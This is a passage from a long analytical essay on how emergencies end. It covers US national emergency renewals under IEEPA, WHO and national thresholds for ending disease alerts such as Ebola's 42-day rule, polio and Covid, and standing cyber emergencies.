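The other four lapses are weaker examples of an expiry date ending an emergency. Jimmy Carter declared a second Iran emergency in April 1980, and when it lapsed the first one was still in force. An emergency that protected Russian money from uranium sales expired in June 2013, a year after Obama had declared a new one that protected the same money. The remaining two were declared in 2020 and covered the power grid and supplies of critical minerals. President Biden did not renew either, but both subjects are covered again, the grid by the new emergency and minerals by an energy emergency to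 which President Trump added mineral production in March 2025. In nearly fifty years, H1N1 is the only subject that an expiry date has clearly removed from the list of emergencies for good.

The Brennan Center also says that an emergency declared in 1995 over Iranian oil "technically lapsed" for two months in 2018, which is doubtful. The renewal notices were nearly 14 months apart, dated 13 January 2017 and 12 March 2018, but the Act counts from the anniversary of the declaration, 15 March, and both notices appeared within the 90 days before an anniversary. The emergency also covered much of the sanctions regime against Iran, which the government kept enforcing throughout, so either the date of the notice had no effect or nobody noticed the effect.

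### What presidents end, and why

Presidents have ended 32 emergencies by order, but that count overstates how well official judgement ends emergencies. In 11 of these cases, another emergency took over the same subject or already covered it. Three emergencies over the former Yugoslavia, for instance, gave way to one over the Western Balkans, which is still in force. Another nine subjects later returned under a new declaration. President Reagan's emergency over Nicaragua ended in 1990, and President Trump declared a new one in 2018.

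That leaves 12 endings with no successor in the list. Most followed a change that anyone could recognise. The emergency over Panama ended in April 1990, a few months after American troops removed its ruler, Manuel Noriega. The one over Haiti ended after its exiled president returned, and those over Angola's UNITA rebels, Sierra Leone and Liberia ended after wars stopped. The Zimbabwe emergency is an exception. When President Biden ended it in 2024, the Treasury moved some of the people it had sanctioned, including Zimbabwe's president, to a worldwide programme on human-rights abuse.

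South Africa is the most instructive of the 12. Reagan declared that emergency in 1985 to restrict trade with the apartheid government. In 1986 Congress passed its own sanctions law over his veto and listed what South Africa had to do before the sanctions would end: free Nelson Mandela and other political prisoners, lift its own state of emergency, legalise opposition parties, repeal two central apartheid laws and agree to negotiate. In July 1991 President George H. W. Bush found that it had done all of this, and ended both the sanctions under that law and the emergency. The conditions worked like a measured trigger, although they were not numerical. Bush might have ended the sanctions without them, since apartheid was already collapsing, but they at least kept the requirements from changing.

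Emergencies have become much less likely to end within ten years. Of the 30 declared between November 1979 and January 2001, 18 ended within that time. Of the next 26, declared between June 2001 and November 2015, only four did. Seven of the 18 early endings only merged one emergency into another, but without them the early rate would still be more than twice the later one.

The titles in the list suggest a reason. Many early orders banned trade with a whole country, such as Nicaragua, South Africa or Libya. American exporters lost business, so people with influence wanted each emergency to end. Later orders mostly freeze the property of "certain persons" who contribute to a conflict or undermine democracy. These measures cost Americans very little and are fairer to ordinary people in the countries concerned, but almost nobody in Washington has a reason to press for their removal. It is also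 harder to tell when the problems they address are over. The conflict in eastern Congo, the subject of an emergency since 2006, eases and worsens without stopping, so its end would be harder to date than the fall of a government.

Emergencies that began with one event tend to be shorter. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, President George W. Bush used an emergency to suspend a wage law for federal building projects in the area, and revoked it within two months. The Covid emergency lasted three years and is the only one Congress has ended in the nearly fifty years it has had that power. *Declarations of Future National Emergencies*, CounselStack's annotated copy of the statute, includes the joint resolution that ended it on 10 April 2023. Biden opposed the resolution but signed it. He had already said he would end the emergency on 11 May, so the resolution shortened it by about a month.

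### The renewals of 2026

Presidents give their reasons for renewing an emergency in a notice that usually fits on a page. The Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026) extends the 1979 emergency because relations "have not yet normalized" and the two countries are still carrying out agreements they signed in January 1981. Those agreements ended the crisis that had led to the emergency by freeing the American hostages after 444 days.

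"Normalized" serves as the end condition here, but it is a very loose one, because two governments can be on bad terms for a century.

*Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the emergency declared after the September 11 attacks was renewed for the 25th time this September. The 2024 notice, which CounselStack reproduces, referred to a "continuing and immediate threat" of further attacks. It is hard to see how a threat could be immediate for 23 years, even if it continued for that long.

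President Biden declared an emergency over drug trafficking in December 2021. EconoTimes' *White House Extends Global Illicit Drug Trafficking Emergency One Year* (2026) reports that the notice published on 3 December credits the administration with a 14 percent fall in overdose deaths over a year and a 22 percent fall in fentanyl deaths. The White House still called trafficking an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that causes tens of thousands of deaths a year. The December 2025 notice in the Federal Register had used almost the same words.

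An administration could reasonably answer that tens of thousands of deaths are far too many, and that deaths might rise again if it relaxed its efforts. If the sanctions are keeping deaths down, this may be a case of masking. But the White House has never said how low deaths would have to fall, or how much of the decline came from the sanctions that depend on the emergency. Without a target or an estimate of the sanctions' effect, no fall in deaths could count as a reason to end the emergency. Ending it would also change less than one might expect, because five other emergencies still in force, declared between 1995 and 2025, deal wholly or partly with drug traffickers.

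The trade-deficit emergency has outlasted the tariffs it was declared to support. President Trump declared it in April 2025 to put tariffs on imports from nearly every country. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the statute he had relied on does not allow tariffs, and he withdrew them the same day. Five weeks later the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Trade Practices* (2026) extended the emergency for another year. The declaration still had some use, because a separate order had kept a connected measure that ended duty-free entry for small parcels. Nixon's 1971 import surcharge also left behind an emergency that stayed in force after the surcharge ended, and Congress passed the 1976 Act because of emergencies like that one.

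By then the administration was already rebuilding the tariffs under ordinary law. *Replacing IEEPA Tariffs* (2026), from the American Action Forum, a centre-right policy institute, describes two new investigations under the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs on countries found to trade unfairly. This route requires an investigation first, but not an emergency.

Congress barely takes part in renewing emergencies. According to *Two Minutes on the Floor, Four Emergencies Renewed, and a Nuclear Rulebook* (2026), from the government-procedure blog Bureaucracy Times, the House met for two minutes on 5 November 2026 and the Senate for 29 seconds. The official record for that day included four renewals. Such short sittings are routine when members are away, so they don't show that members had no objections. Members had nothing to vote on, because the Act requires only that Congress receive the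 renewal notice.

### The key to a sanctions programme

Most American emergencies last because of a second statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). It lets the president freeze foreign property and ban transactions in response to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad, but only after declaring a national emergency over that threat. About nine in ten of the emergencies now in force depend on it.

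A sanctions programme begins when the president declares an emergency and orders a freeze on the property of a class of people, such as those who finance a particular militia. The Treasury then adds names to the class, often for years. Banks must block the accounts of each person named, and Americans must stop doing business with that person. If the declaration lapses, the freeze generally loses its legal basis and the money can move again.

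A president who considers ending an emergency therefore has to decide whether to release everyone on the list at once, on a fixed date. The targets would call their release a victory. If one of them later paid for an attack, reporters would find that the president hadn't signed the renewal notice. Renewal takes one page and no political capital, so presidents have almost no incentive to outweigh the fear of blame that also discourages ministers from ending emergencies.

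The Iraq emergency shows that a declaration can outlast its original purpose. President George W. Bush declared it in May 2003 to protect Iraq's oil revenue and reconstruction fund from creditors. According to the Brennan Center, Obama ended those protections in May 2014 but left the emergency in place. President Trump renewed it in May 2026. It probably remains in force because an August 2003 order used it to freeze the assets of Saddam Hussein's former officials. The government cannot end the declaration without also ending every measure that depends on it, which is a smaller version of the problem Israel had with honey and detention.

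Export controls came to depend on an open-ended emergency because the ordinary law behind them had an expiry date. That law let the government restrict sales of sensitive technology, and Congress repeatedly failed to renew it in time. Each time, the president declared an emergency to keep the rules in force. The Brennan Center lists six emergencies titled "Continuation of Export Control Regulations", and the sixth, declared in August 2001, is still in effect.

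### Are the renewals harmless?

One defence of this record is that "emergency" has become a technical term. On this view, an emergency over Belarus is the legal label for a list of frozen bank accounts. It does not put soldiers on American streets or suspend anyone's right to a trial. Both parties support most of the sanctions, and Congress could end any programme it disliked if two-thirds of its members agreed. Because of the yearly notice, an official must at least check that each programme still exists.

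This is about right for many of the 52 emergencies. Nobody has shown that renewing the emergency over the Central African Republic harms Americans, and it probably makes things harder for some violent people.

Presidents can put an old declaration to new uses. In March 2015, President Obama declared an emergency over Venezuela to freeze the property of certain officials and bar them from the United States. Ten years later, President Trump used the same emergency to threaten tariffs on any country that imported Venezuelan oil. He did not have to declare a new emergency or explain what had become urgent, because renewals had kept the 2015 emergency in force. The Supreme Court ruled out tariffs under IEEPA in February 2026, but its ruling did not end the emergency.

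The post-9/11 emergency has a similar history. It lets the president call up reservists and suspend certain limits on military personnel. In October 2017 President Trump added the power to recall retired officers beyond the usual limit. The Pentagon said this would help the Air Force with a pilot shortage, though the Air Force had no plans to use the power at the time. A pilot shortage is a staffing problem that develops over years, and an emergency declared over the 9/11 attacks should not be the legal basis for addressing it.

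These examples also weaken the argument that sanctions fall only on foreigners. Tariffs raise prices for American buyers, and recall orders apply to retired Americans. More generally, a declaration that a country is under extraordinary threat conveys very little when 52 such declarations are in force. Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, quotes Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 warning that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies", and argues that both Congress and the courts must now restrain their use.

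### Making Congress vote

The usual reform proposal would make emergencies end, instead of continuing, when Congress does nothing. Senator Mike Lee's ARTICLE ONE Act, first introduced in 2019, would end a new emergency after 30 days unless both houses approved it. Approved emergencies would need renewed approval every year. A president could still act at once, but could no longer use a veto to keep an emergency going, because it would lapse without Congress's approval.

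The idea has support in both parties, usually more in the one that does not hold the White House. The House passed a version in December 2021 as part of a larger bill on presidential power, but the Senate never took it up. In 2024 committees in both houses approved similar bills, which went no further. None had become law by December 2026, and the drug-trafficking notice published that month still relied on the president's power to renew an emergency without Congress. Any bill that has not passed will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

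The main versions of the ARTICLE ONE Act would not cover most of the emergencies on the Brennan Center's list, because they exempt ordinary sanctions under IEEPA, which would still be renewed by yearly notice. If the Act had been in force since 1976, it would probably have ended the 2019 border emergency within weeks and made Congress vote each year on the post-9/11 emergency. The Iran emergency would still be in force after 47 years.

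The exemption has practical grounds. Without it, Congress would face about one renewal a week, and members would either approve them in batches or miss some. If Congress missed a vote on Belarus because its timetable was crowded, frozen money would be released. The history of export controls suggests that this is a real risk.

A better solution for long sanctions programmes is probably to authorise them without a declared emergency. Congress has already done this in several sanctions laws, which let the president freeze property under IEEPA without declaring one. It could pass a similar law for each programme that has lasted, say, five years, and specify what the targets would have to do to get off the list, as it did for South Africa. The president would lose some bargaining power, because lifting sanctions early in exchange for a concession might need a vote in Congress. The law could include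 a waiver for such cases.

Congress would also have to end the old emergency when the new law took effect. It passed a permanent export-control law in 2018, but that law did not replace a few provisions of the old statute, which still depended on the emergency declared in August 2001. President Trump renewed that emergency in August 2025.

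## Can anyone measure when a lasting disease stops being an emergency?

American presidents renew emergencies over drug trafficking and Iran without any agreed measure of when either threat is over. For Ebola, by contrast, the World Health Organization recommends declaring an outbreak over after 42 days without a new case.

### Counting to 42

The 42-day wait is based on Ebola's incubation period, the time between infection and the first symptoms, which is at most 21 days. WHO (2014) explained at the end of Nigeria's outbreak that 42 days is twice that maximum. After 21 days, anyone the last patient infected should already be ill. The second 21 days allow for mistakes, such as doctors missing a patient with mild symptoms who infected someone else.

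The count also needs an exact starting day, and WHO has defined it in more than one way. In Nigeria it was the last day anyone had contact with a confirmed or probable case. In Guinea a year later, it was the day the last patient tested negative for the second time, according to WHO Regional Office for Africa's *End of Ebola transmission in Guinea* (2015). *Optimizing the timing of an end-of-outbreak declaration* describes WHO's guidance as counting from the last possible exposure to a recorded case, which usually means the patient's recovery or safe burial. Counting from the day the patient fell ill would be simpler but riskier, because patients are infectious while they are ill and their bodies remain so after death.

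During the West African Ebola epidemic of 2013 to 2016, a WHO subcommittee set the date on which each outbreak ended. In 2026 Uganda's government set its own date, declaring its outbreak over on 28 July, 12 days into the count that began when it discharged its last patient on 16 July. allAfrica's *WHO Defends Uganda's Early Declaration of End to Ebola Outbreak* (2026) reports that WHO's regional director, Mohamed Janabi, wanted people to judge Uganda by how well its response worked rather than by strict timelines. Some Ugandan officials had opposed declaring an outbreak at all because of the damage to the economy.

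Uganda had some grounds for confidence, since 15 of its 20 patients were Congolese people who had crossed the border for treatment. WHO and Africa CDC, the African Union's health agency, later announced the end too. WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Uganda ends Ebola outbreak following completion of 42-day countdown* (2026) is dated 27 August, 42 days after the last discharge. No new case had appeared by then, so the early declaration did no visible harm. But the government could not have known on 28 July that none would appear, because someone infected in mid-July might not have had symptoms yet.

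### How often the rule is wrong

Djaafara, Imai and colleagues (2020), in *A Quantitative Framework for Defining the End of an Infectious Disease Outbreak*, used simulated Ebola outbreaks to test the rule that an outbreak is over 42 days after the last patient recovers or dies. They concluded that 42 days is too short and that the rule is too sensitive to unreported cases. They proposed a preliminary declaration 63 days after the last patient's first symptoms, followed by 90 days of closer surveillance.

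Whether the 63-day rule is stricter than WHO's depends on how long the last patient was ill. If the patient died 8 days after the first symptoms, WHO's count would end on day 50, before the 63 days were up. If the patient recovered after 30 days, WHO's count would end on day 72, 9 days later than the 63-day rule.

A rough calculation shows how unreported cases can lead to a premature declaration. Suppose doctors have missed one patient, and the virus then passes to one new person every two weeks, so that three more people fall ill within 42 days. If doctors detect 80 percent of cases, the chance that they miss all three is 0.2³, or 0.8 percent. If they detect only half, it is 0.5³, or 12.5 percent. The real risk is probably higher, because a family that hides one sick relative may well hide the next. *An exact method for quantifying the reliability of end-of-epidemic declarations* also concludes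 that under-reporting leads to premature declarations.

The current epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo shows how many patients doctors can miss until it is too late to treat them. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) lists 11,613 confirmed cases there by 17 November. Of the 720 deaths reported in the preceding three weeks, 452 happened outside treatment centres.

Some researchers would replace the fixed wait with a probability calculated for each outbreak. *Exact calculation of end-of-outbreak probabilities using contact tracing data* applies this method to a 2017 outbreak in Likati, in the same country. The results suggest a shorter wait might have been enough, because health workers had traced contacts intensively. But the method also put the probability that the outbreak was over at 0.96 just before the second case appeared. That may have been bad luck,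 or the model's assumptions may have been wrong. A fixed wait leaves out useful information, but it has the advantage that a minister can't shorten it by choosing a more optimistic model.

The rule's record in West Africa was poor at first, with new cases following each of WHO's first five Ebola-free declarations in the three worst-hit countries. WHO declared Liberia free of Ebola in May and September 2015, and WGBH's *West Africa is finally declared Ebola free for now* (2016) notes that at least one new case followed each time. Sierra Leone and Guinea had new cases within months of their first declarations, and Liberia did within months of its third. No new cases followed Nigeria's declaration, which came after a much smaller outbreak with a chain of 19 infections.

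Most of these failures had little to do with the length of the incubation period. Ebola can survive for months in people who have recovered, particularly in semen, so a survivor can start a new outbreak long after the count has finished. WHO's *Latest Ebola outbreak over in Liberia; West Africa is at zero* (2016) announced that all known chains of transmission had stopped, but warned of more flare-ups. Meeting the 42-day rule is fairly good evidence that a known chain has stopped, but it cannot rule out a new one.

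The rule also works only if cases can reach zero. Covid circulates all year and often infects people who never feel ill, so a 42-day count would restart almost every day. Officials could replace zero with a level they are willing to tolerate, but in early 2020 nobody knew what level Covid would settle at.

### How WHO ends a global alert

The International Health Regulations, which bound 196 states in 2024, allow WHO's Director-General to declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). They define a PHEIC as an "extraordinary event" that endangers other countries through the spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. A PHEIC should end when the event no longer fits that definition. But the definition has no numerical thresholds, and "extraordinary" is an awkward test for a disease that has been around for years.

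The WHO Director-General convenes an Emergency Committee of outside experts. Affected countries present their figures to the committee and may propose ending the alert. The committee advises the Director-General, who makes the decision. On 17 November 2026 the committee on Ebola advised that the Congolese epidemic was still a public health emergency of international concern, and Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus agreed the next day.

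WHO's Director-General doesn't have to follow the emergency committee's advice, or even wait for it. In July 2022 he declared a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) over mpox, a viral disease related to smallpox, although committee members opposed this nine to six. In May 2026 he declared one over Ebola before the committee had met, which Health Policy Watch's *Ebola outbreak is a deadly regional threat* describes as a first in WHO's history. The committee met two days later and agreed with him.

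A PHEIC has no expiry date. While it lasts, the Director-General can issue temporary recommendations to governments, for example on vaccinating travellers. *Standing Recommendations under the International Health Regulations (2005)* (Nannini and Burci, 2024) explains that these lapse after three months unless he renews them.

Longer-term advice can continue afterwards as standing recommendations. The Director-General must consult a separate Review Committee before issuing these, and must then submit them to the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO's member states. Neither kind of recommendation is binding, and Nannini and Burci add that the regulations include no way to monitor whether countries follow them.

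Amendments in force since 19 September 2025 added a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency". It applies to a PHEIC that meets four further conditions, or, for the first three, is at high risk of meeting them:

- the disease spreads widely to and within several countries;
- it exceeds what their health systems can handle;
- it causes substantial social or economic disruption;
- it requires rapid, fair and closely coordinated international action.

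These conditions are more specific about what makes a health crisis exceptional, but they still contain no numbers. WHO has decided that neither polio nor the current Ebola epidemic meets them. The United States and several other countries had asked for a more gradual system with intermediate alerts. The Director-General can now lower a pandemic emergency to a PHEIC, but below a PHEIC he can still issue only standing recommendations.

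### Three diseases under one definition

| Disease | PHEIC declared | PHEIC ended | The disease at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid | 30 January 2020 | 5 May 2023 | About one reported death every three minutes |
| Mpox, first time | 23 July 2022 | 11 May 2023 | Almost 90% fewer cases in three months than in the previous three |
| Mpox, second time | 14 August 2024 | 5 September 2025 | Cases and deaths falling steadily in the worst-hit countries |
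| Polio | 5 May 2014 | Still in force | Ten cases in Pakistan in 2026 by late November |

Covid was doing far more harm when the WHO alert ended than when it began, although a well-designed trigger normally ends an alert at a lower level of harm than the one that starts it. At the start, WHO knew of fewer than 100 cases and no deaths outside China. In the four weeks to 30 April 2023, countries reported about 2.8 million cases and 17,000 deaths.

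The contrast makes sense if the alert was a response to what might happen next. In January 2020 a new virus was spreading through a population with no immunity. By May 2023 the Emergency Committee could point to falling deaths, fewer hospital and intensive care admissions, and high immunity from vaccines and past infection. About 82 percent of people over 60 had completed their first course of vaccine. The committee still saw a risk from new variants, but it thought it was time to move to long-term management.

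WHO never said how far deaths or its other measures had to fall before it would end the COVID-19 emergency. In September 2022 Tedros said weekly deaths were at their lowest since March 2020, but the alert continued for almost eight more months. In January 2023 WHO's emergency committee kept it in place after more than 170,000 deaths in eight weeks, many of them in China. A reasonable committee might have chosen a date several months earlier or later from the same evidence.

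WHO's handling of mpox shows that ending an alert can be reversible. WHO ended the first alert as cases fell sharply in Europe and the Americas, and issued standing recommendations that were due to expire on 20 August 2024. Six days before that date, Tedros declared a second PHEIC because a more severe branch of the virus was spreading in central Africa. Ending the first alert was not necessarily a mistake, since the second concerned a largely different outbreak. The second declaration showed that WHO could declare a new alert quickly, which makes ending an old one less dangerous.

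WHO ended the second alert in September 2025, citing falling cases and deaths and a better understanding of how the disease spreads. Africa CDC kept its own continental emergency in force then. The two organisations had much the same figures but were responsible for different populations. In August 2026, WHO's African office reported continuing transmission of the virus in Guinea-Bissau.

Polio has very few cases by comparison, but WHO has still not ended its emergency alert. WHO's *Statement of the Thirtieth Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2021) reported in November that there had been no new case of wild polio since January, compared with 129 in the same period of 2020. Over three months, only one of 163 sewage and other environmental samples in Pakistan had tested positive. The committee still agreed unanimously that polio remained a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC).

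The committee was worried about large numbers of unvaccinated children in Afghanistan, and about outbreaks of a second kind of polio in 30 countries. This kind comes from the weakened virus in the oral vaccine, which can regain the ability to paralyse people if it circulates long enough where few are immune. Vaccination campaigns also kept the count of wild cases low, which masked the risk. Pakistan's 74 cases in 2024 supported the committee's caution. The count has fallen again, but Xinhua's *Pakistan reports 10th polio case of 2026* (2026) says the country's December campaign aims to reach more than 45 million children.

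### Polio's precise rules and missing end date

WHO has measurable triggers for individual countries with polio. It normally stops treating a country as infected 13 months after its last case, which includes one month for testing and reporting. The country then stays on a list of vulnerable states for another 12 months, so the temporary recommendations usually apply to it for at least 25 months after its last case.

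The committee can vary this. In 2021, only nine months after the last detection in China, it accepted that the country was no longer infected, because it found China's evidence convincing. The committee held its 46th meeting on 30 September 2026, and WHO published the statement from it on 13 November. TravelHealthPro's *Polio* lists 21 countries and territories whose status changed in that statement.

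There is no similar rule for ending the alert as a whole. The committee reviews polio against eradication targets, and these have slipped. CGTN (2023) reported that the target in August 2023 was to eradicate wild polio and stop outbreaks of the main vaccine-derived type by the end of that year. By May 2026, the target was to interrupt wild polio in 2026 and stop the vaccine-derived outbreaks by 2028, according to WHO's *Statement of the Forty-fifth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). If the emergency lasts until eradication, its length depends on a goal that governments have repeatedly missed.

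Frequent review has not forced a decision either. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Public Health Emergency Status* records that the Director-General asked in 2014 for a reassessment every three months. The Kabul Tribune's *WHO Extends Global Polio Emergency as Afghanistan and Pakistan Remain Endemic* reports that WHO announced the conclusions of the May 2026 meeting on 25 August, so the public waited more than a full review period to read the reasons.

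Article 15 of the regulations also sets a longer time limit, under which temporary recommendations may not continue beyond the second World Health Assembly after the declaration. On a plain reading, the limit for polio was May 2015. WHO has kept extending the polio recommendations, and could perhaps argue that each review counts as a new determination. That argument would make the limit almost meaningless, much as a power to redeclare emergencies would have done to the time limit on Michigan's governor.

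The committee has known for years that the length of the alert is a problem. In 2023 it encouraged discussion of standing recommendations, but thought it was too early to end the PHEIC because the virus could still spread abroad. Standing recommendations can contain the same measures as temporary ones, including vaccination for travellers, so those measures could continue after the PHEIC ends. The main loss would be the urgency that the word "emergency" conveys to governments and donors. That urgency matters to a campaign that has to reach almost every child, but it is hard to sustain for 12 years.

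### Reopening thresholds that did not last

National governments went further than WHO during Covid by publishing numerical thresholds. In May 2020 Germany's federal and state leaders agreed that any district with more than 50 new infections per 100,000 people in a week must bring back restrictions. They based the figure largely on how many cases local health offices could trace. In February 2021, with a more contagious variant spreading, they set a stricter level of 35 for reopening shops. Three weeks later they allowed limited shopping at levels up to 100.

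That April, parliament made 100 the trigger for a nationwide "emergency brake", which included night curfews. The measures began in a district after three days above the threshold and ended after five working days below it. The law was set to expire on 30 June, by which time the national rate was about 5. Both the threshold and the expiry date worked, though vaccines and summer weather probably helped.

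In September 2021, with most adults vaccinated, Germany's parliament replaced infections with hospital admissions as the main measure. Over the previous 16 months, the country had used infection thresholds of 50, 35 and 100.

The United States made a similar change. In 2021 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended indoor masks in any county with at least 50 new cases per 100,000 people in a week. In February 2022 it began to rely mainly on hospital admissions and occupied beds, and recommended masks for the general public only in counties at the highest of three levels. About 70 percent of Americans lived outside those counties on the first day. A county with a steady 150 weekly cases per 100,000 could therefore have gone from being advised to mask to not being advised to overnight.

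New York City promised to close its schools if 3 percent of Covid tests came back positive, and it did so in November 2020. Parents objected that restaurants were still open. Within two weeks the mayor abandoned the rule and announced that primary schools would reopen, although the rate was still above 3 percent.

A government can change its threshold in good faith. Vaccination made the average infection much less dangerous, so a limit of 50 infections represented far less illness in 2022 than in 2020. A government that kept its original limit would have restricted people for a smaller risk. Hospital admissions are a better long-term indicator because they track harm more closely, but they rise a week or more after infections do. The New York case is different, because nothing about the virus had changed in two weeks. The city had found that it didn't want to accept the consequences of the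 threshold it had set.

Case thresholds also lost their meaning as testing declined. A reported rate of 50 means a true rate of about 100 if laboratories detect half of all infections, but 500 if they detect one in ten. England ended free tests for most people in April 2022, and many people elsewhere switched to home tests whose results nobody counted. For another year, a British survey kept swabbing a random sample of households, so its results did not depend on who chose to get tested. That survey stopped in March 2023, while the alert was still in force.

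In May 2023 the CDC also dropped its three-level system. The federal public health emergency, separate from the one Congress had ended a month earlier, was expiring, and laboratories would no longer have to report their results. The legal end of the emergency therefore helped remove the data that could have shown whether ending it was wise.

### Do epidemics end socially first?

Many historians would not be surprised that these thresholds were abandoned. Charles Rosenberg, in *What Is an Epidemic?* (1989), compared epidemics to plays that build to a crisis and then "drift toward closure". Charters and Heitman also treat the end as partly negotiated. David Robertson and Peter Doshi argued in *The end of the pandemic will not be televised* (2021) that no dashboard figure would mark the end of the Covid pandemic. They think a pandemic is over when people stop organising their lives around it,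 and that constant attention to the numbers can delay this.

Covid fits this account fairly well. Denmark lifted its domestic restrictions on 1 February 2022, with recorded infections near their peak, and stopped classing the disease as a critical threat to society. WHO's alert lasted another 15 months. But Danish officials cited high vaccination and the small number of patients in intensive care, so attitudes changed partly because the disease had changed.

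China is a better test because the political change came before the rise in immunity. After street protests in November 2022, the government abandoned most of its strict controls within about two weeks. The virus then spread through most of the population, and hospitals recorded almost 60,000 deaths in five weeks. The restrictions ended for social and political reasons, as the historians would expect, but the worst of the epidemic came afterwards.

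Ebola is harder to fit. Liberia's epidemic was officially declared over in May 2015, and Liberians had every reason to want it to be, but new cases brought back contact tracing and isolation within weeks. A society can hardly ignore a disease that often kills half of those it infects, though it can learn to live with one that kills a small share. WHO ended its West African Ebola alert in March 2016 while a new cluster of cases was active in Guinea, but the decision had a biological basis. Infection Control Today's *WHO declares Ebola no longer public health emergency* (2016) records that all three countries had by then met the criteria for stopping the original chains of transmission.

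Most people in rich countries stopped fearing polio decades ago, after vaccines had nearly eliminated it there. The global alert for polio began only in 2014 and is still in force, although most of the public has probably never heard of it. An official emergency can therefore continue long after the public has stopped worrying, especially if its purpose is to keep attention on a disease that people would otherwise forget.

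The thesis is also difficult to disprove, because historians have no agreed sign of a social ending. One could pick whichever date fits, such as the day people stopped wearing masks, restaurants filled up, or newspapers moved the death count off the front page. The thesis is more convincing as a claim about official decisions, because no biological event determined when Denmark, China or WHO acted, although biology limited how long a premature ending could last.

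Charters and Heitman's point that an epidemic ends at different times for different groups holds up best. By late 2022 mpox was fading from the news in Europe and North America, but it went on spreading in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. People with weak immune systems still faced a serious risk from Covid after most other people had stopped taking precautions. National averages hide these differences, so a government ending a health emergency could also publish the remaining risk for the worst-affected groups and say which protections those groups will keep.

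## Does cyber conflict ever end?

Ebola's 42-day rule is twice the disease's longest known incubation period, but computer intrusions have no such limit. In February 2024, American agencies reported that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group they linked to the Chinese government, had kept access to some infrastructure operators' networks for at least five years. An equivalent rule for intrusions would require at least ten years without any sign of an intruder.

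### The theory of cyber persistence

Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett argue in *Cyber Persistence Theory* (2022) that states compete in cyberspace all the time, mostly below the level of war. Networks keep rivals constantly within reach of each other, and software always contains flaws that nobody has yet found or fixed. On this theory, a state that waits for an attack becomes steadily less secure against rivals that keep looking for openings. This differs from nuclear deterrence, where a state can protect itself by threatening retaliation that it never has to carry out.

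The theory also explains why this competition rarely turns into war. Stealing the plans of a fighter jet does not justify an armed response, but such gains add up over the years. Rivals who can get much of what they want this way have good reason to avoid starting a war. If so, cyber conflict can continue without either side winning or losing, and no decisive battle or peace treaty ends it.

US Cyber Command adopted a similar doctrine in 2018, under which its staff operate continuously in foreign networks instead of waiting for an attack. American behaviour since then is weak evidence for the theory, because Goldman and Harknett had both worked with the command and it may only have been following their advice.

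Relations between the United States and China offer a better test. In September 2015 the two governments agreed not to steal companies' secrets for commercial gain. The security company FireEye reported the next year that break-ins by groups it linked to China had fallen by about 90 percent in two years, a decline that began before the agreement. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise. Part of a cyber conflict can evidently subside for a while, which is easy to overlook given the theory's emphasis on constant competition. But the return of the break-ins supports the claim that a lull doesn't mean the conflict has ended.

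*Cyber War as an Intelligence Contest* (2019), by the intelligence scholar Joshua Rovner, instead treats most cyber conflict as spying and sabotage by new means. On his view, too, it has no obvious end, but states have lived with foreign spies for centuries and mostly deal with them through permanent agencies and ordinary criminal law.

Both accounts weaken a government's case for keeping a cyber emergency in force, because emergency powers are for exceptional conditions and these scholars describe the conflict as normal. A government that accepts their view still has a good argument for permanent cyber defences.

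### A renewal without a finish line

President Obama declared a national emergency on 1 April 2015, citing the "increasing prevalence and severity" of malicious cyber activity from outside the United States. The emergency lets the government freeze the property of people abroad who are responsible for serious attacks, such as one that disables a power network.

President Trump extended the national emergency over malicious cyber activities for another year on 24 March 2026. His Federal Register notice, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026), gives one reason: the activities "continue to pose an unusual and extraordinary threat". It contains no figures and no condition for ending the emergency. The previous year's notice, on govinfo, uses almost the same words. The main change is that the 2026 notice lists one more executive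 order that relies on the emergency.

Presidents have put this emergency to new uses, as they did with the one over Venezuela. A December 2016 order extended the sanctions to people who interfere with elections. Another, in January 2021, was meant to make cloud-computing companies check their foreign customers' identities. President Biden's 2023 order on artificial intelligence relied partly on the emergency. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but the emergency continued.

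Obama's wording could have supplied an end condition. If the emergency was that attacks were becoming more common and more severe, the government could have published a yearly measure of both and ended the emergency after, say, three years without an increase. The country might never have met this condition, but each renewal would have required evidence that attacks were still increasing, not just a notice.

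### Closing an incident

The rival view is that governments should declare emergencies over particular incidents, which do end. In May 2021 Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to much of the eastern United States, shut its pipeline after an attack with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The Department of Transportation let drivers carrying fuel in 17 states and Washington, D.C. work longer hours until the emergency ended or 8 June, whichever came first. The pipeline restarted within a week. Because the emergency was over a fuel shortage, the department could end it without deciding whether ransomware was still a threat.

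Later that year, Congress applied the same idea to cyber incidents in general. The Cyber Response and Recovery Act lets the Secretary of Homeland Security declare a "significant incident" if a specific attack has happened or is about to happen, and other resources will probably not be enough. The declaration opens a fund that can pay for help to victims, including private companies. The declaration ends after 120 days, or sooner if the secretary decides it is no longer necessary.

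The secretary can renew a declaration as often as necessary without a vote in Congress, the same weakness that let the energy department keep the Campbell coal plant open. But each declaration must concern a specific incident, so the secretary could not easily stretch one to cover hacking in general. The secretary must also publish each declaration within 72 hours.

No one knows how well the 120-day limit works, because the secretary appears to have made no declaration by the end of 2024. Yet in that year ransomware disrupted payments to hospitals and pharmacies across the country, and Chinese hackers were found inside several American telephone companies. The government could already give some help under its ordinary powers, and Congress had put only $20 million a year into the fund. The law is due to expire in November 2028, so Congress may have to decide whether to keep it before it has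 been used.

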